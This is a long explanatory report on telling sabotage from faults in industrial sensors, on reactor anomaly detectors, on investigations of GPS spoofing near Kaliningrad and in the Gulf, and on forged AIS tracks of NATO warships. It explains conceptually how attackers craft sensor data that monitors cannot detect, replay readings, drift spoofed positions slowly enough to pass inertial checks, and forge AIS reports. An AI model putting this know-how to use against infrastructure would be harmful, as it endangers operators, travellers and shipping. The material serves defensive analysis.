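When the attacker changes one meter, the alarm sounds and the false reading stands out. When he changes two, the alarm still sounds, but the accurate meter is now the one that differs from the others, and an engineer who trusts the majority would replace it. When he changes all three, the operators believe the pressure is 13 and have no reason to doubt it.

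Now suppose there is no attacker, but a technician has calibrated all three meters against a reference gauge that was wrong by 3. The readings are again 13.1, 12.9 and 13.0, so nobody can tell the technician's mistake from the attack by analysing them.

An attacker on a power grid usually needs to reach only a small fraction of the meters, since each meter's reading depends only on conditions nearby. If four of a grid's 1,000 meters depend on the voltage in a town at the end of a line, he can mislead operators about that voltage by changing those four readings consistently. He must know the relevant part of *H* and be able to alter the readings at the meters or on their way to the control room.

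### Attacks that no monitor can detect

A real pressure does not jump from 10 to 13 in an instant, so a monitor can also check how readings change over time. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out how much this helps. By their criterion, no monitor can detect an attack if the system, operating normally from some other starting state, could have produced exactly the same readings. The monitor has only the readings and its model of the system, so it must give the same result in both cases.

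A static monitor checks each moment separately, so it misses every attack that changes the physical process but leaves the meters accurate. If someone opens a valve and drains a tank, the level and pressure meters both correctly show less water, and they agree. A dynamic monitor also has a model of how fast the level should fall with the valve closed, so it can detect that the tank is emptying too quickly.

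To deceive a dynamic monitor, an attacker has to keep the readings consistent with the physics of the system at every moment. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that he can do this only if the system's internal state can change in a way that his false readings hide completely or that no meter registers. They designed two undetectable attacks on model systems. One steals water from a reservoir in a water network by changing both the flow and the measurements, and the other destabilises a power system with three generators.

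Identifying which meter is false is harder than detecting that one of them is. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attacker who controls *k* parts of a system can sometimes avoid identification if and only if an attacker who controls up to 2*k* parts could avoid detection. With the three meters, for example, an attacker has to change all three to remain undetected, but only two to make the accurate meter look like the false one.

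These results assume that the system is linear, meaning that the effects of separate inputs add up. They also assume that the attacker knows everything about the system, including its current state. Real attackers know less, so they would often make mistakes that a monitor could catch. But noise helps attackers hide small changes, and an attack that is undetectable without noise remains undetectable with it.

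Pasqualetti and colleagues represent attacks and genuine failures as an unknown input to the system, so the same equations describe both. If a fault and an attack can produce the same input, no detector can use the readings alone to distinguish them.

### A secret signal in the controls

A replay is easier to catch than the worst attacks in this theory. Mo and Sinopoli studied replays in 2009, and *A One-Class Explainable AI Framework for Identification of Non-Stationary Concurrent False Data* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) summarises their findings. During a replay, a standard residual alarm comes to behave almost as if there were no attack, because recorded readings are as consistent as live ones. Mo and Sinopoli proposed *watermarking*, adding a small random signal to the control commands and checking that the readings respond to it.

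Suppose a computer raises or lowers the speed of a pump by 1 percent every second, at random. The true pressure follows these changes after a short delay, but a recording from yesterday follows yesterday's changes. The monitor can multiply each change in speed by the change in pressure reported after that delay, then average the results. The average will be clearly positive for live readings and close to zero for replayed ones, and the two become easier to tell apart the longer the monitor runs. However, the random changes keep the pump from running quite as its operators would like, so better detection means worse control.

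Watermarking does not remove the theoretical limit. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that an attacker can design an undetectable attack without knowing the secret signal. In a linear system, the effect of the attack is added to the response to the signal. If an attacker adds 3 to live readings instead of replacing them with old ones, the readings still rise and fall with the pump, but around 13 instead of 10. The technician's calibration mistake would have the same effect. A watermark therefore shows that readings are live, but not that they are accurate. Some navigation satellites add cryptographic signatures to their signals for a similar purpose.

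A missing watermark does not prove an attack either. A sensor frozen at one value will not respond to the pump, and neither will an old recording that a server sends by accident after a restart. In 2020, Zhao and Smidts added a second statistical test to separate false data from other anomalies. Vasili, Dahm and colleagues (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, object that this method and the original watermarking both relied on linear models and steady conditions, and that their inventors tested them only on synthetic data.

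A watermark might have exposed the looped sensor readings at Natanz if a computer separate from the infected controllers had checked for it. If the controllers had done the checking, the attackers could have switched off the check or read the secret signal.

### Protected sensors and network logs

Another defence is to put some meters beyond the attacker's reach. He then has to choose an error *c* that leaves those meters unchanged. If $H_p$ is the part of the measurement model that describes them, this means that

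$$H_p c = 0$$

If the protected meters alone determine the whole state, the only solution is *c* = 0, and the attacker cannot shift the estimate without changing the residual. In the three-meter example, one protected meter is enough. A grid with 500 unknown voltages would need at least 500 in the right places, so an operator with a limited budget has to choose which parts of the grid to protect.

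Protecting a meter does not guard against the calibration mistake, because the technician may have used the same faulty gauge on it. An independent meter helps with both problems if it has been calibrated separately and the attacker cannot reach it. Dual phenomenology applies the same idea to missile warning. If a fourth, independent meter reads 10 while the other three read 13, the operators know that something is wrong but not whether a technician or an intruder caused it.

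They have to look for that answer outside the readings. A calibration record may show that one technician adjusted all three meters with one gauge on the day the readings changed. A network log may show that someone logged in to the computer that collects the readings and altered its settings. Dahm and colleagues mention another possible clue, that false data can arrive slightly late, but they warn that an intruder already inside a network can inject recorded data without triggering any network alarm. A clean log is therefore only weak evidence of a fault, and weaker still if the intruder could edit it.

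Taheri, Khorasani and colleagues (2020), in *Cyber Attack and Machine Induced Fault Detection and Isolation Methodologies*, distinguish tampering from faults by running one estimator at the plant and an identical one in the control room. A broken pump or sensor changes the readings before they leave the plant, so it affects both estimators equally. Tampering with the commands or readings on the link between plant and control room makes the estimators disagree, so a difference between their estimates indicates tampering rather than a fault.

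This method solves the problem of identical readings by comparing the same reading at two places. It assumes that attackers can tamper only with communication links and cannot reach all the channels between the two estimators. Stuxnet would have violated the first assumption, because it ran inside the plant's controllers. An estimator that relied on an infected controller would have received the replayed readings, and so would its twin in the control room. Taheri and colleagues tested their method in simulations.

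### Classifying an anomaly as a fault or an attack

Some methods try to distinguish attacks from faults by their physical effects alone. In *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, Roy and Dey (2023) describe earlier work on power grids, where protective relays disconnect a line when a short circuit occurs. An attacker can also disconnect the line by sending a false command. Researchers told the two apart by checking the current, which surges in a real short circuit but not after a false command. This works as long as the attacker cannot also falsify the current measurement.

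Roy and Dey's own method generalises the idea. An attacker who has taken over the controls can push a system only in the ways that the controls can push it, while a physical fault pushes it in ways that engineers may know from studying earlier failures. A filter estimates the unexplained push, *η*. The method then compares how far that push is from each set of possibilities:

$$M(\eta) = \text{distance from possible attacks} - \text{distance from possible faults}$$

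A negative *M* indicates an attack and a positive *M* a fault.

Roy and Dey's simulated system has two variables. The controls push them in the ratio 3 to 2, and the fault pushes them in the ratio 2 to 5. Suppose the filter detects an unexplained push of 6 on the first variable and 4 on the second. This matches the controls' 3 to 2 ratio exactly, so its distance from the possible attacks is zero. Its distance from the possible faults is about 4.1, so *M* is about −4.1 and the method reports an attack. Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack, and the method classified both correctly. In the fault case, the filter took about 0.2 seconds to reach the right answer.

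The assumptions are strict. The engineers must know in advance what faults and attacks can do. The sensors must measure every variable and be free of tampering, a condition that a replay like the one at Natanz would violate. Faults and attacks must also never happen at the same time.

The method can also give a confident but wrong answer about a new kind of fault. If the fault pushes only the first variable, by 1, its distance from the possible attacks is about 0.55 and from the known faults about 0.93, so the method would report an attack. It can mistake an attack for a fault, too. Roy and Dey show that an attacker can imitate a fault whenever the controls can produce the same push. For example, an attack that orders a valve to close looks identical to a fault that makes the valve stick shut.

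### Tests on reactor data in 2025

Three experiments published in 2025 applied machine learning to recordings from real equipment. Two used PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University with fully digital controls. Dahm and colleagues simulated an attacker who makes the reactor appear to shut down while it is still running at high power. They trained a neural network on recordings of normal operation to predict the neutron count, a measure of the reactor's power, five seconds ahead. The residual was the difference between the predicted and reported counts.

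They falsified one, two or five signals but did not change the signals that indicate whether each control rod is moving. A simple threshold classified only 66 to 77 percent of the seconds in the attack recordings correctly. After they averaged the residual over 5 and 60 seconds, accuracy rose to 93 percent, with false alarms in less than 1 percent of normal operation. The accuracy figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the published figures imply that only about a third of the seconds contained an attack, so an alarm that never sounded would have been right about 66 percent of the time. The improved method caught about 81 percent of the attacked seconds. It mostly missed the beginning of each attack, before the false power reading had started to fall.

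Dahm and colleagues then applied rules to find the cause. For example, they classify an event as false data if the recorded position of a control rod changes for two readings in a row while the movement signal indicates that the rod is still. They argue that an equipment malfunction could not produce this pattern, but a broken position sensor presumably could, and they did not test one. They tested the rules on ordinary operation, rapid power changes and real emergency shutdowns. The results show that the rules can distinguish false data from dramatic but genuine events, but not whether they can tell sabotage from a sensor fault.

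The rules were also less effective when the false signals agreed with each other. When only the neutron count was false, it no longer matched the separate signal for its rate of change, so every anomaly broke a rule. Only about a quarter of the anomalies broke a rule when both signals were false but consistent.

Vasili and colleagues reversed the deception, which made it more like Stuxnet. They looped 20 seconds of data from steady operation five times to hide a real emergency shutdown, replaying between one and six of the nine monitored signals. Their neural network learned to compress and reconstruct normal readings, so a poor reconstruction indicated something unfamiliar. A second program then calculated how much each signal contributed to the reconstruction error.

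At the threshold the researchers preferred, the system correctly classified at least 96 percent of the time steps, including those in normal operation, and identified the individual replayed signals with 95 to 99 percent accuracy. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold after comparing results for normal and attacked data, which an operator could not do before a real attack.

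In every test, Vasili and colleagues deliberately left three signals true so that something would contradict the recording. If an attacker had replayed all nine signals, the network would have received 100 seconds of data showing ordinary steady operation, and only the person who pressed the shutdown button would have had reason to doubt it. Vasili and colleagues do not try to separate replay from sensor malfunction in depth. They consider that problem adequately addressed by earlier studies, but one of those, by Dahm and colleagues, never included a malfunctioning sensor.

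The third experiment tested a much wider range of attacks, with weaker results. Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure*, used data from a test facility at Argonne National Laboratory that circulates hot liquid sodium, as some reactor designs do, but contains no reactor. They recorded 214 sensors and settings for 30 days, then altered copies of the recordings. They tested every combination of 15 types of attack, five levels of severity and four detection methods, for a total of 300 runs.

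They scored each run by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen piece of attacked data a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen piece of normal data. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The best method, which looks for abrupt changes in a signal's statistics, averaged 0.785. The other three averaged between 0.580 and 0.636.

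The study's summary gives a range of 0.592 to 0.739 across attack types, but the detailed results include two higher scores, 0.812 for sudden temperature spikes and 0.903 for readings that broke the laws of thermodynamics. Replay scored 0.643. The lowest score, 0.592, was for an attack that gradually made the sensors less precise and added noise, much as ageing does. Imitating a common fault makes an attack harder to detect, and here the detectors did only slightly better than chance.

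Some simulated attacks were tiny. At the lowest severity, a false temperature spike was at most a tenth of a degree and lasted about 36 seconds, and missing it would probably do no harm. But small attacks do not explain most of the low scores, because severity made little difference to detection in most scenarios. In two scenarios, the more severe attacks were harder to detect.

The Argonne scores are not directly comparable with the Purdue percentages, which measure accuracy at one chosen threshold. The Purdue researchers also studied a single dramatic event, a shutdown, in a reactor whose main signals are closely connected. The Argonne team had to find small changes among 214 signals, many of them largely unrelated.

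Blakely and colleagues compared each altered recording with the unaltered recording from the same period, so their scores measure how well a detector separates altered data from normal data. To test whether it could separate sabotage from ageing, they would also have needed recordings from sensors that had really aged.

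## Satellite-navigation spoofing around the Baltic and the Gulf

Researchers who study satellite navigation can record real attacks every day, rather than inventing them as engineers must to test a reactor's defences. Aircraft and ships broadcast their positions, and anyone with a suitable radio can collect the false positions that spoofing produces. Investigators have used many such recordings to trace interference around the Baltic to transmitters in Russia. A single brief incident leaves far less evidence, and even locating a transmitter precisely does not establish whom its operators meant to target.

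### How a receiver calculates its position

The American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou work in much the same way. Each satellite transmits its own position and the time. A receiver measures how long the signal took to arrive and multiplies that by the speed of light to get a distance. Because the receiver's clock is slightly wrong, every distance is wrong too, and engineers call the result a *pseudorange*:

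$$\rho_i = \lVert s_i - r \rVert + c\,b + e_i$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the pseudorange to satellite *i*, $s_i$ the satellite's position, *r* the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light, *b* the error of the receiver's clock and $e_i$ noise. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A clock error of one microsecond shifts every pseudorange by about 300 metres.

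Satellite-navigation signals are very faint when they reach the ground. ICAO's *Infraction of the Convention on International Civil Aviation by the Russian Federation* (2025), a paper from the UN's civil-aviation body, puts them between −160 and −130 dBm. It puts the interfering signals that European states measured between −120 and −80 dBm. Each increase of 10 on this scale means ten times the power, so the weakest interference was ten times as strong as the strongest satellite signal, and the strongest interference was 100,000 times as strong.

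### How false signals take over

The crude way to spoof a receiver is to jam it until it loses the satellites, then transmit false signals for it to find when it searches again. *Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening to an airliner near Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave between Poland and Lithuania. The airliner's receiver lost its position, reported a false one, lost that too and then recovered the true one.

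A more careful attacker avoids the gap by matching the timing and frequency of the real signals and gradually overpowering them, according to *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025). Once the receiver is following the false signals, the attacker can shift its calculated position away from the true one. *Meaconing*, a form of replay, needs less skill. The attacker picks up real satellite signals, delays and amplifies them, and rebroadcasts them.

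When all the false signals come from one transmitter, they all travel the same distance to a given receiver. That distance adds the same amount to every pseudorange, so the calculation treats it as clock error and the false position stays the same. An aircraft 50 km from the transmitter and another 250 km away will both calculate the same position. Only their clocks will differ, by about two thirds of a millisecond.

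### Clues that separate spoofing from a fault

A wrong position may have an innocent cause. The open textbook chapter *Navigation Spoofing and ECD* lists weak signals and reflections as causes alongside spoofing, and a receiver can also break.

False signals are often too strong, and their strengths can also be too similar. Real satellites are at different heights in the sky, so their signals reach the antenna at different strengths, which change separately as an aircraft banks. Signals from one transmitter rise and fall together, and *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection* treats this as a sign of spoofing. However, a damaged antenna cable can also weaken every signal at once, and an attacker who matches the strength of the real signals will pass a simple check for excess power. CHIP's *Zagłuszanie to jedno. Fałszowanie GPS jest groźniejsze, bo wygląda jak prawda* reports that Oak Ridge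 National Laboratory in the United States has built a portable detector that analyses the raw radio signal and works even when false signals match real ones in strength. The article gives no error rates.

The direction the signals come from is a better clue. Real satellite signals arrive from all over the sky, while those from a single transmitter arrive from one direction, which a receiver with several antennas can measure. A broken receiver is unlikely to produce that pattern. But many receivers have only one antenna, and an attacker with several transmitters can send false signals from different directions.

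Sudden clock changes are easier to notice. A pilot quoted in NDTV's *Signal Interference Hits Passenger Planes Amid War In Middle East* said that the aircraft's clock sometimes starts running backwards during interference. But faulty clocks also jump, and timing errors can make an aircraft appear to jump on a map without any interference. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026), which analyses about 607 million aircraft reports from Northeast Asia, therefore checks each apparent jump against neighbouring reports from the same aircraft. An attacker who aligns his signals with the real ones before moving them causes no jump.

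An inertial reference system calculates an aircraft's movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers, without radio signals. Comparing its position with the satellite position reveals a 300 km jump at once, but the inertial system's own errors grow with time. If it can be 2 km off after an hour, an attacker who shifts the false position by half a metre per second moves it only 1.8 km in that time, which looks like ordinary drift. In some aircraft, satellite positions also correct the inertial system, so a false position can corrupt the inertial readings needed to detect it. The altimeter provides another check because it measures air pressure. Lo and colleagues note that the gap between pressure altitude and GPS altitude normally changes slowly, so a sudden change suggests spoofing, unless the attacker has chosen the right height.

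Comparing many receivers is especially useful for telling spoofing from a fault, because a fault usually affects one aircraft, while a spoofer can put dozens in the same false place at once. The comparison does not help when the attacker targets a single receiver, and a software error shared by many receivers could make them fail alike without any attack. An attacker can also send each drone in a swarm a different signal, so that the whole swarm moves by the same amount. The drones would still be the right distance apart, so comparing their positions would not reveal the attack. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) addresses this case using the fact that a nearby transmitter, unlike a distant satellite, is at a noticeably different distance and angle from each drone.

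Galileo also offers a cryptographic check called OSNMA (Open Service Navigation Message Authentication). A satellite adds a code to its message, and the system releases the key a little later, so a receiver can verify that the message came from Galileo but a forger cannot produce the code in time. The code does not stop an attacker from replaying the genuine signal (meaconing), and a delay of 10 microseconds adds 3 km to the measured distance. A failed check does not prove spoofing, because jamming or a weak signal can garble the message. OSNMA would not protect the positions that aircraft currently broadcast, which Lo and colleagues say rely on a single civilian GPS signal.

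Military signals have limits too. In March 2026 a military analyst called one of BeiDou's signals "essentially unjammable". Todd Humphreys, a navigation engineer at the University of Texas, replied in *Fact-Checking Misleading Claim that China's BeiDou is "Unjammable"* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2026) that BeiDou is subject to the same physics as every other system.

### Finding a transmitter from aircraft broadcasts

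Nearly every commercial aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position about twice a second through a system called ADS-B (Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast). The broadcasts are unencrypted and include a quality rating for the position, and volunteers with ground receivers share them online. Jamming usually lowers the rating or interrupts the position reports, while spoofing shows up as impossible jumps, unlikely speeds or aircraft appearing to cluster in one spot.

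The false position a spoofed receiver reports is weak evidence of where the transmitter is. In April 2024, navigation apps placed drivers in Israel as far away as Beirut, and The Jewish Press' *Israeli Air Base Source of GPS Spoofing Attacks, say Researchers* (2024) links the disruption to the Israeli military's own operations.

To find the transmitter, investigators first need the true positions of the affected aircraft. They can estimate these from the flight path before and after the interference, or calculate them from the times at which an aircraft's broadcast reached several ground stations. They then look for the transmitter location that best explains which aircraft lost good navigation. Interference weakens with the square of the distance, so an aircraft twice as far away receives a quarter of the power. The curve of the Earth sets an outer limit. For a transmitter at ground level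 and an aircraft at a height of *h* metres, the range in kilometres is roughly

$$d \approx 4.1\sqrt{h}$$

which gives about 410 km for an aircraft at 10,000 metres. *Locating GNSS Interference Sources using ADS-B with Non-linear Least Squares* (2025) describes an algorithm that estimates both the transmitter's power and its location, and tests it on interference near Denver's airport in 2022.

How well aircraft reports locate a transmitter depends on where the aircraft happen to fly. Flights on every side of the transmitter limit where it could be, but if they all pass on one side, a weak transmitter nearby and a strong one farther away can explain the same reports almost equally well.

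In 2017, Jansen, Schäfer and colleagues proposed locating a spoofer from the false positions that aircraft report (*Localization of Spoofing Devices using a Large-scale Air Traffic Surveillance System*). If the false track moves, an aircraft farther from the transmitter receives each point of it slightly later. In their simulations, reports from at least four aircraft narrowed the search to a radius of less than 10 km within minutes. But if the false track moves at 200 km/h and one aircraft is 200 km farther away than another, their reported positions differ by only about 4 centimetres, far too little to see in a single broadcast.

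### Two suspected sources in the eastern Mediterranean

A Chinese military team applied this kind of analysis to the 2026 war with Iran. Du Lan of the People's Liberation Army's Information Engineering University led the study, according to JawaPos' *Ilmuwan Tiongkok Petakan Dua Sumber Gangguan GPS yang Diduga Terkait Militer Israel* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report of 16 October. A peer-reviewed Chinese journal published the study on 7 October. The team examined 43 days of flight data, from 27 February, the day before the first US and Israeli strikes, to 10 April. They selected tracks with impossible speeds, then used limits on time, place and altitude to remove data errors and ordinary manoeuvres.

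They estimated that the interference came from two areas at sea, one about 80 km north-west of Haifa and the other about 30 km north-west of the Gaza Strip, with errors of 10.9 to 18.9 km. They suspect the Israeli military was responsible but did not explain why they focused on Israel. The South China Morning Post could not independently verify the claims.

Both areas are at sea, even at the edge of the stated errors. Either the transmitters were on ships or aircraft, or the method put them in the wrong place. The second explanation is plausible because airlines suspended many flights in the region after the strikes. If most of the remaining traffic passed over the Mediterranean, the estimate could have shifted towards it. An error margin calculated from the same flight data might not reveal such a bias, and nobody has published a test of the result against a transmitter at a known location.

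The team also thinks the northern source used moving false tracks against long-range attack drones such as Iran's Shahed-136, and the southern source used a fixed false position against cheap short-range drones flown from Gaza and by the Houthis in Yemen. Houthi drones don't fit the short-range description well, since a drone from Yemen has to fly well over 1,000 km to reach Israel. The researchers say they cannot confirm the actual targets.

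An earlier American study used a different method and found a source on land. According to Michigan Public (2024), Humphreys and his students traced false signals with receivers in low Earth orbit. A satellite's motion shifts the frequency of the signals it receives from the ground, and how that shift changes during a pass can show where a signal came from. *Single-Satellite-Based Geolocation of Broadcast GNSS Spoofers from Low Earth Orbit* (2025) is about doing this with one satellite. Humphreys and his colleague Zach Clements were confident that the source was Ein Shemer, an airfield in northern Israel. The Israeli military declined to comment. Their finding does not disprove the Chinese estimate, because the studies are two years apart and transmitters can move.

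Israel's dealings with its neighbours are better evidence of who was responsible than either calculation. *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, a record kept by the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, shows that in March 2025 Israel had not identified any source on its territory that matched the complaints from Jordan and Egypt. After meeting both countries in July, Israel promised to transmit only against imminent threats to life or critical infrastructure, and for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By the end of the year nobody had complained again.

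### The evidence against Kaliningrad

The case for a Russian source in the Baltic rests on several kinds of measurement. In June 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Sweden presented their measurements to ICAO's Council. The share of flights with interference in their airspace had risen from about 7.5 percent in May 2024 to 27.4 percent in April 2025, when 41,282 flights were affected.

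The six states also triangulated the transmitters by taking bearings from monitoring stations on the ground and in the air and finding where the lines crossed. They located several jammers and spoofers in Kaliningrad, Pskov, St Petersburg and Smolensk. The excerpt that ICAO published gives no bearings or margins of error, but an Estonian document from February 2025 reports that the regulator, Tarbijakaitse ja Tehnilise Järelevalve Amet, took bearings of 26 to 27 degrees and 70 to 72 degrees from Narva, on the Russian border, to two sources in Russia's Leningrad Region. A bearing from one station does not give a distance, but one accurate to within a degree or two rules out a source in most other directions.

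The six states have weaker evidence for a spoofer they place in Rostov, in southern Russia. They cite 293 flights whose reported positions circled the city, but Rostov is not among the sites they triangulated, and a false position does not show where the spoofing signal came from.

All six governments are openly opposed to Russia, so independent data matter. Lo and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, found that aircraft reported poor GPS quality in every direction from Kaliningrad, out to about 250 km, as expected if the jammer were there. They date regular spoofing there to about 9 November 2024. Their own receiver in the Polish port of Gdynia, about 90 km across the water, occasionally picked up jamming on two frequencies but no spoofing. A receiver at sea level in Gdynia should normally be over the horizon from the jammer, and they think unusual atmospheric conditions carried the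 signal farther.

Lithuania's communications regulator says the spoofing has since spread. Its deputy head, Darius Kuliesius, told Reuters in May 2026 that Russia had added antennas in Kaliningrad and could now affect receivers up to 450 km away, according to Mediafax. This range is plausible for an airliner at 12,000 metres, which has a line of sight to the ground of about that distance, but not for a car or a ship.

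A 2026 Polish report concludes that jammers in Kaliningrad and on Russia's "shadow fleet", the ageing tankers it uses to evade sanctions, can reach more than two thirds of Poland at cruising altitude. Spider's Web's *Nowa fala ataków na sygnał GPS w Polsce. Nie ufajcie nawigacji* names the report's authors as Jerzy Proficz, Mariusz Figurski and Wojciech Żurawski, the last of whom works for the defence ministry. The figure describes how far the signals can reach, not how much of the country has interference at any given time. If some transmitters are on ships, investigators would need fresh bearings each time to locate them, whereas they can refine their estimate of a fixed site's position over months. Poland is testing a network of 100 sensors.

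Researchers noticed the interference long before international bodies reached a finding. In March 2025 the ITU's Radio Regulations Board concluded that measurements placed the source on Russian territory. ICAO's Council wrote to Russia on 7 July and gave it 30 days to respond, but received no answer. On 2 September the Council decided that the interference violated the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. Inside GNSS reports that ICAO's assembly condemned Russia and North Korea in October, about eleven months after regular spoofing began at Kaliningrad.

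ICAO made no measurements of its own and did not identify a military unit. It did not need to identify one, because the rules make each state responsible for stopping harmful transmissions from its territory. Whether the same evidence would support a more serious accusation depends on the legal standard for accusing a state. The interference continued after the findings, and in 2026 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania told the ITU that it had begun to affect mobile-phone networks as well.

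### Ursula von der Leyen's flight to Plovdiv

The Baltic investigators had thousands of flights to compare, but officials had only one after European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen flew from Warsaw to Plovdiv, Bulgaria, on 31 August 2025. The Financial Times reported the next day that suspected Russian interference had kept her aircraft circling for an hour, and that the pilots had landed using paper maps. In McNeil (2025), *Russia suspected of jamming navigation on European Commission president's plane, official says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed the jamming. The Commission said its information about Russian interference came from the Bulgarian authorities.

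Evidence soon contradicted much of this account, as Nilsson-Julien and Jones (2025) explain in *Conflicting reports emerge on suspected Russian GPS jamming*. The tracking service Flightradar24 found that the flight took only nine minutes longer than scheduled and that the aircraft reported good GPS quality from take-off to landing. Bulgarian officials said that the pilots had landed using a ground-based radio system, not paper maps. But a recording emerged in which the pilot told air traffic control of "issues with the GPS".

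On 4 September Bulgaria's transport minister denied that his government had given the Commission any information about the matter. The prime minister said there was no evidence of prolonged jamming around the airport, then added that ground instruments could have missed interference on board. He ordered an investigation, although officials had earlier said there would be none. The transport minister said Europe's aviation safety agency still had to examine the aircraft's computers. Bulgaria does not appear to have published a result. In May 2026 Mediafax was still reporting that the pilots had used paper maps.

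The flight data make strong, continuous jamming unlikely, because that would normally have lowered the quality rating, but they do not rule out spoofing. *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring* notes that methods relying on these ratings can miss position jumps when the ratings are good. Mahmoud Elsanhoury of Finland's Vaasa University told Nilsson-Julien and Jones that a good signal combined with a pilot flying in circles was a strong sign of spoofing. His argument depends on the circling, and the nine-minute delay contradicts the claim that the plane circled for an hour. Flightradar24's spokesman said the problem could have been inside the aircraft.

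The location is weak evidence that Russia was responsible. Plovdiv is about 1,400 km from Kaliningrad, three times the range that Kuliesius gives. Warsaw, where the flight began, is less than 300 km from Kaliningrad, and ICAO's paper warns that interference can affect an aircraft's systems until it reaches its destination. The problem could therefore have begun early in the flight, but the reports of good GPS quality cover that part too. The aircraft's records might show whether a receiver failed or accepted a false signal. Without them, the public evidence supports only the conclusion that there was a GPS problem of unknown cause.

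Even when interference with an important passenger's plane is certain, the passenger may not be the target. After a flight to Lithuania in 2026, Romania's acting defence minister, Radu Miruță, said the signal had been jammed, but "not necessarily for our plane", because the jamming covered the whole area.

### Ships in the Gulf and the question of the target

On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran, navigation failed on more than 1,100 commercial ships in the waters of the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Oman and Iran. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) attributes the count to the shipping intelligence company Windward. Ships appeared to be at airports, at a nuclear power plant and on Iranian land. Some tankers turned back, and others stopped transmitting their positions.

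Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 655 affected ships between the start of the war and 3 March, far fewer than Windward found in a single day, so the two companies evidently count different things. Both depend on AIS (Automatic Identification System), the maritime counterpart of ADS-B. AIS gives little information about the quality of a position. Lo and colleagues show that position reports can stop because the ship has lost GPS or because no station received its transmissions. They can tell the two apart if other messages from the ship keep arriving. Someone can also fabricate AIS position reports without interfering with GPS, as happened with the tracks of NATO warships in 2020 and 2021.

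Although the interference affected more than 1,100 ships on the first day of the war, Hunt reports that commercial ships were not the target. Armed forces on all sides use jamming and spoofing to disrupt drones and missiles, and Ramsey Faragher of the Royal Institute of Navigation calls the technique an "easy, straightforward shield" against drones. A broadcast signal affects every unprotected receiver in its path, whatever flag the ship flies. Even if investigators had traced the signals to one hilltop on the first day, the location alone would not have shown whether the operators were protecting a nearby base or trying to close the Strait of Hormuz.

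The size and speed of a false track can give clues to its intended target. Lo and colleagues found circles and other patterns 2 to 11 km across in Russia, but circles of only 60 to 400 metres in Myanmar, where opponents of the junta fly small commercial drones. They suggest that the larger Russian tracks are meant for cruise missiles or fixed-wing drones. As evidence, they cite the false track at Smolensk, whose speed of about 200 km/h is close to the Shahed-136's cruising speed of 185 km/h and far below an airliner's 900 km/h. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they give the speed as about 200 knots (370 km/h), which would not match the drone but is still too slow for an airliner at cruising altitude.

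The timing of the interference is further evidence. Kuliesius said that interference around Kaliningrad peaks during Ukrainian drone attacks on Russia, which suggests a defensive purpose. But he also called it a permanent Russian provocation against European security. The ITU's board noted in 2025 that Russia was interfering deliberately "to protect its infrastructure". It is unclear from the board's published summary whether Russia had admitted this.

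A government that spoofs signals for defense may also have other purposes. Russia has known for years that its transmitters disrupt airliners, and it may regard the disruption as a side effect it can ignore or as a benefit. In the Gulf, a government that wanted to slow tankers could transmit the same false tracks it would use against drones, and do so while drones were in the air.

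## The false tracks of NATO warships in 2020 and 2021

In 2020 and 2021, ship-tracking websites showed dozens of warships on voyages they had apparently never made. Ships caught in satellite-navigation spoofing broadcast wrong positions themselves, but these warships had probably broadcast none of the positions shown. An analyst compared the tracks with satellite images and showed that somebody had invented at least some of the voyages, but he could not find out who.

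### How an invented voyage reaches a website

AIS exists to stop ships from colliding. A ship under way broadcasts its position, course, speed and an identity number called an MMSI every 2 to 10 seconds on two radio channels. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in the message proves who sent it. The sender fills in the number, so anyone with a software-defined radio can send a well-formed report under any ship's number. Public websites list the numbers of many warships.

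A forger can also create false tracks without a radio. Tracking websites collect reports from satellites and from shore receivers, whose owners upload the signals they pick up, and a contributor can add invented reports to that stream. Bjorn Bergman, an analyst for the environmental groups Global Fishing Watch and SkyTruth, describes an early case in *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks* (Global Fishing Watch, July 2021). Sailing boats appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the reports came from shore antennas with a typical range of 60 miles at most. The boats belonged to simulated races, and whoever ran the races had fed their positions into a public AIS site.

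A forged radio message appears on the screens of real ships within range, and their crews may change course to avoid a vessel that isn't there. Invented data appear only on the websites and in the services that take data from them. Decision-support systems that use commercially bought data may also receive the invented data.

### Two warships at the dock in Odesa

The British destroyer HMS Defender and the Dutch frigate HNLMS Evertsen arrived in Odesa, Ukraine, on 18 June 2021. That night the website MarineTraffic showed them leaving port and sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. A live webcam showed both ships still docked in Odesa, about 180 miles away.

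The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites* describes another false track, on 29 June, that put the destroyer USS Ross five miles off Crimea with a Ukrainian patrol boat. Another webcam showed the Ross in Odesa, and the US Navy confirmed that it had been there since 27 June.

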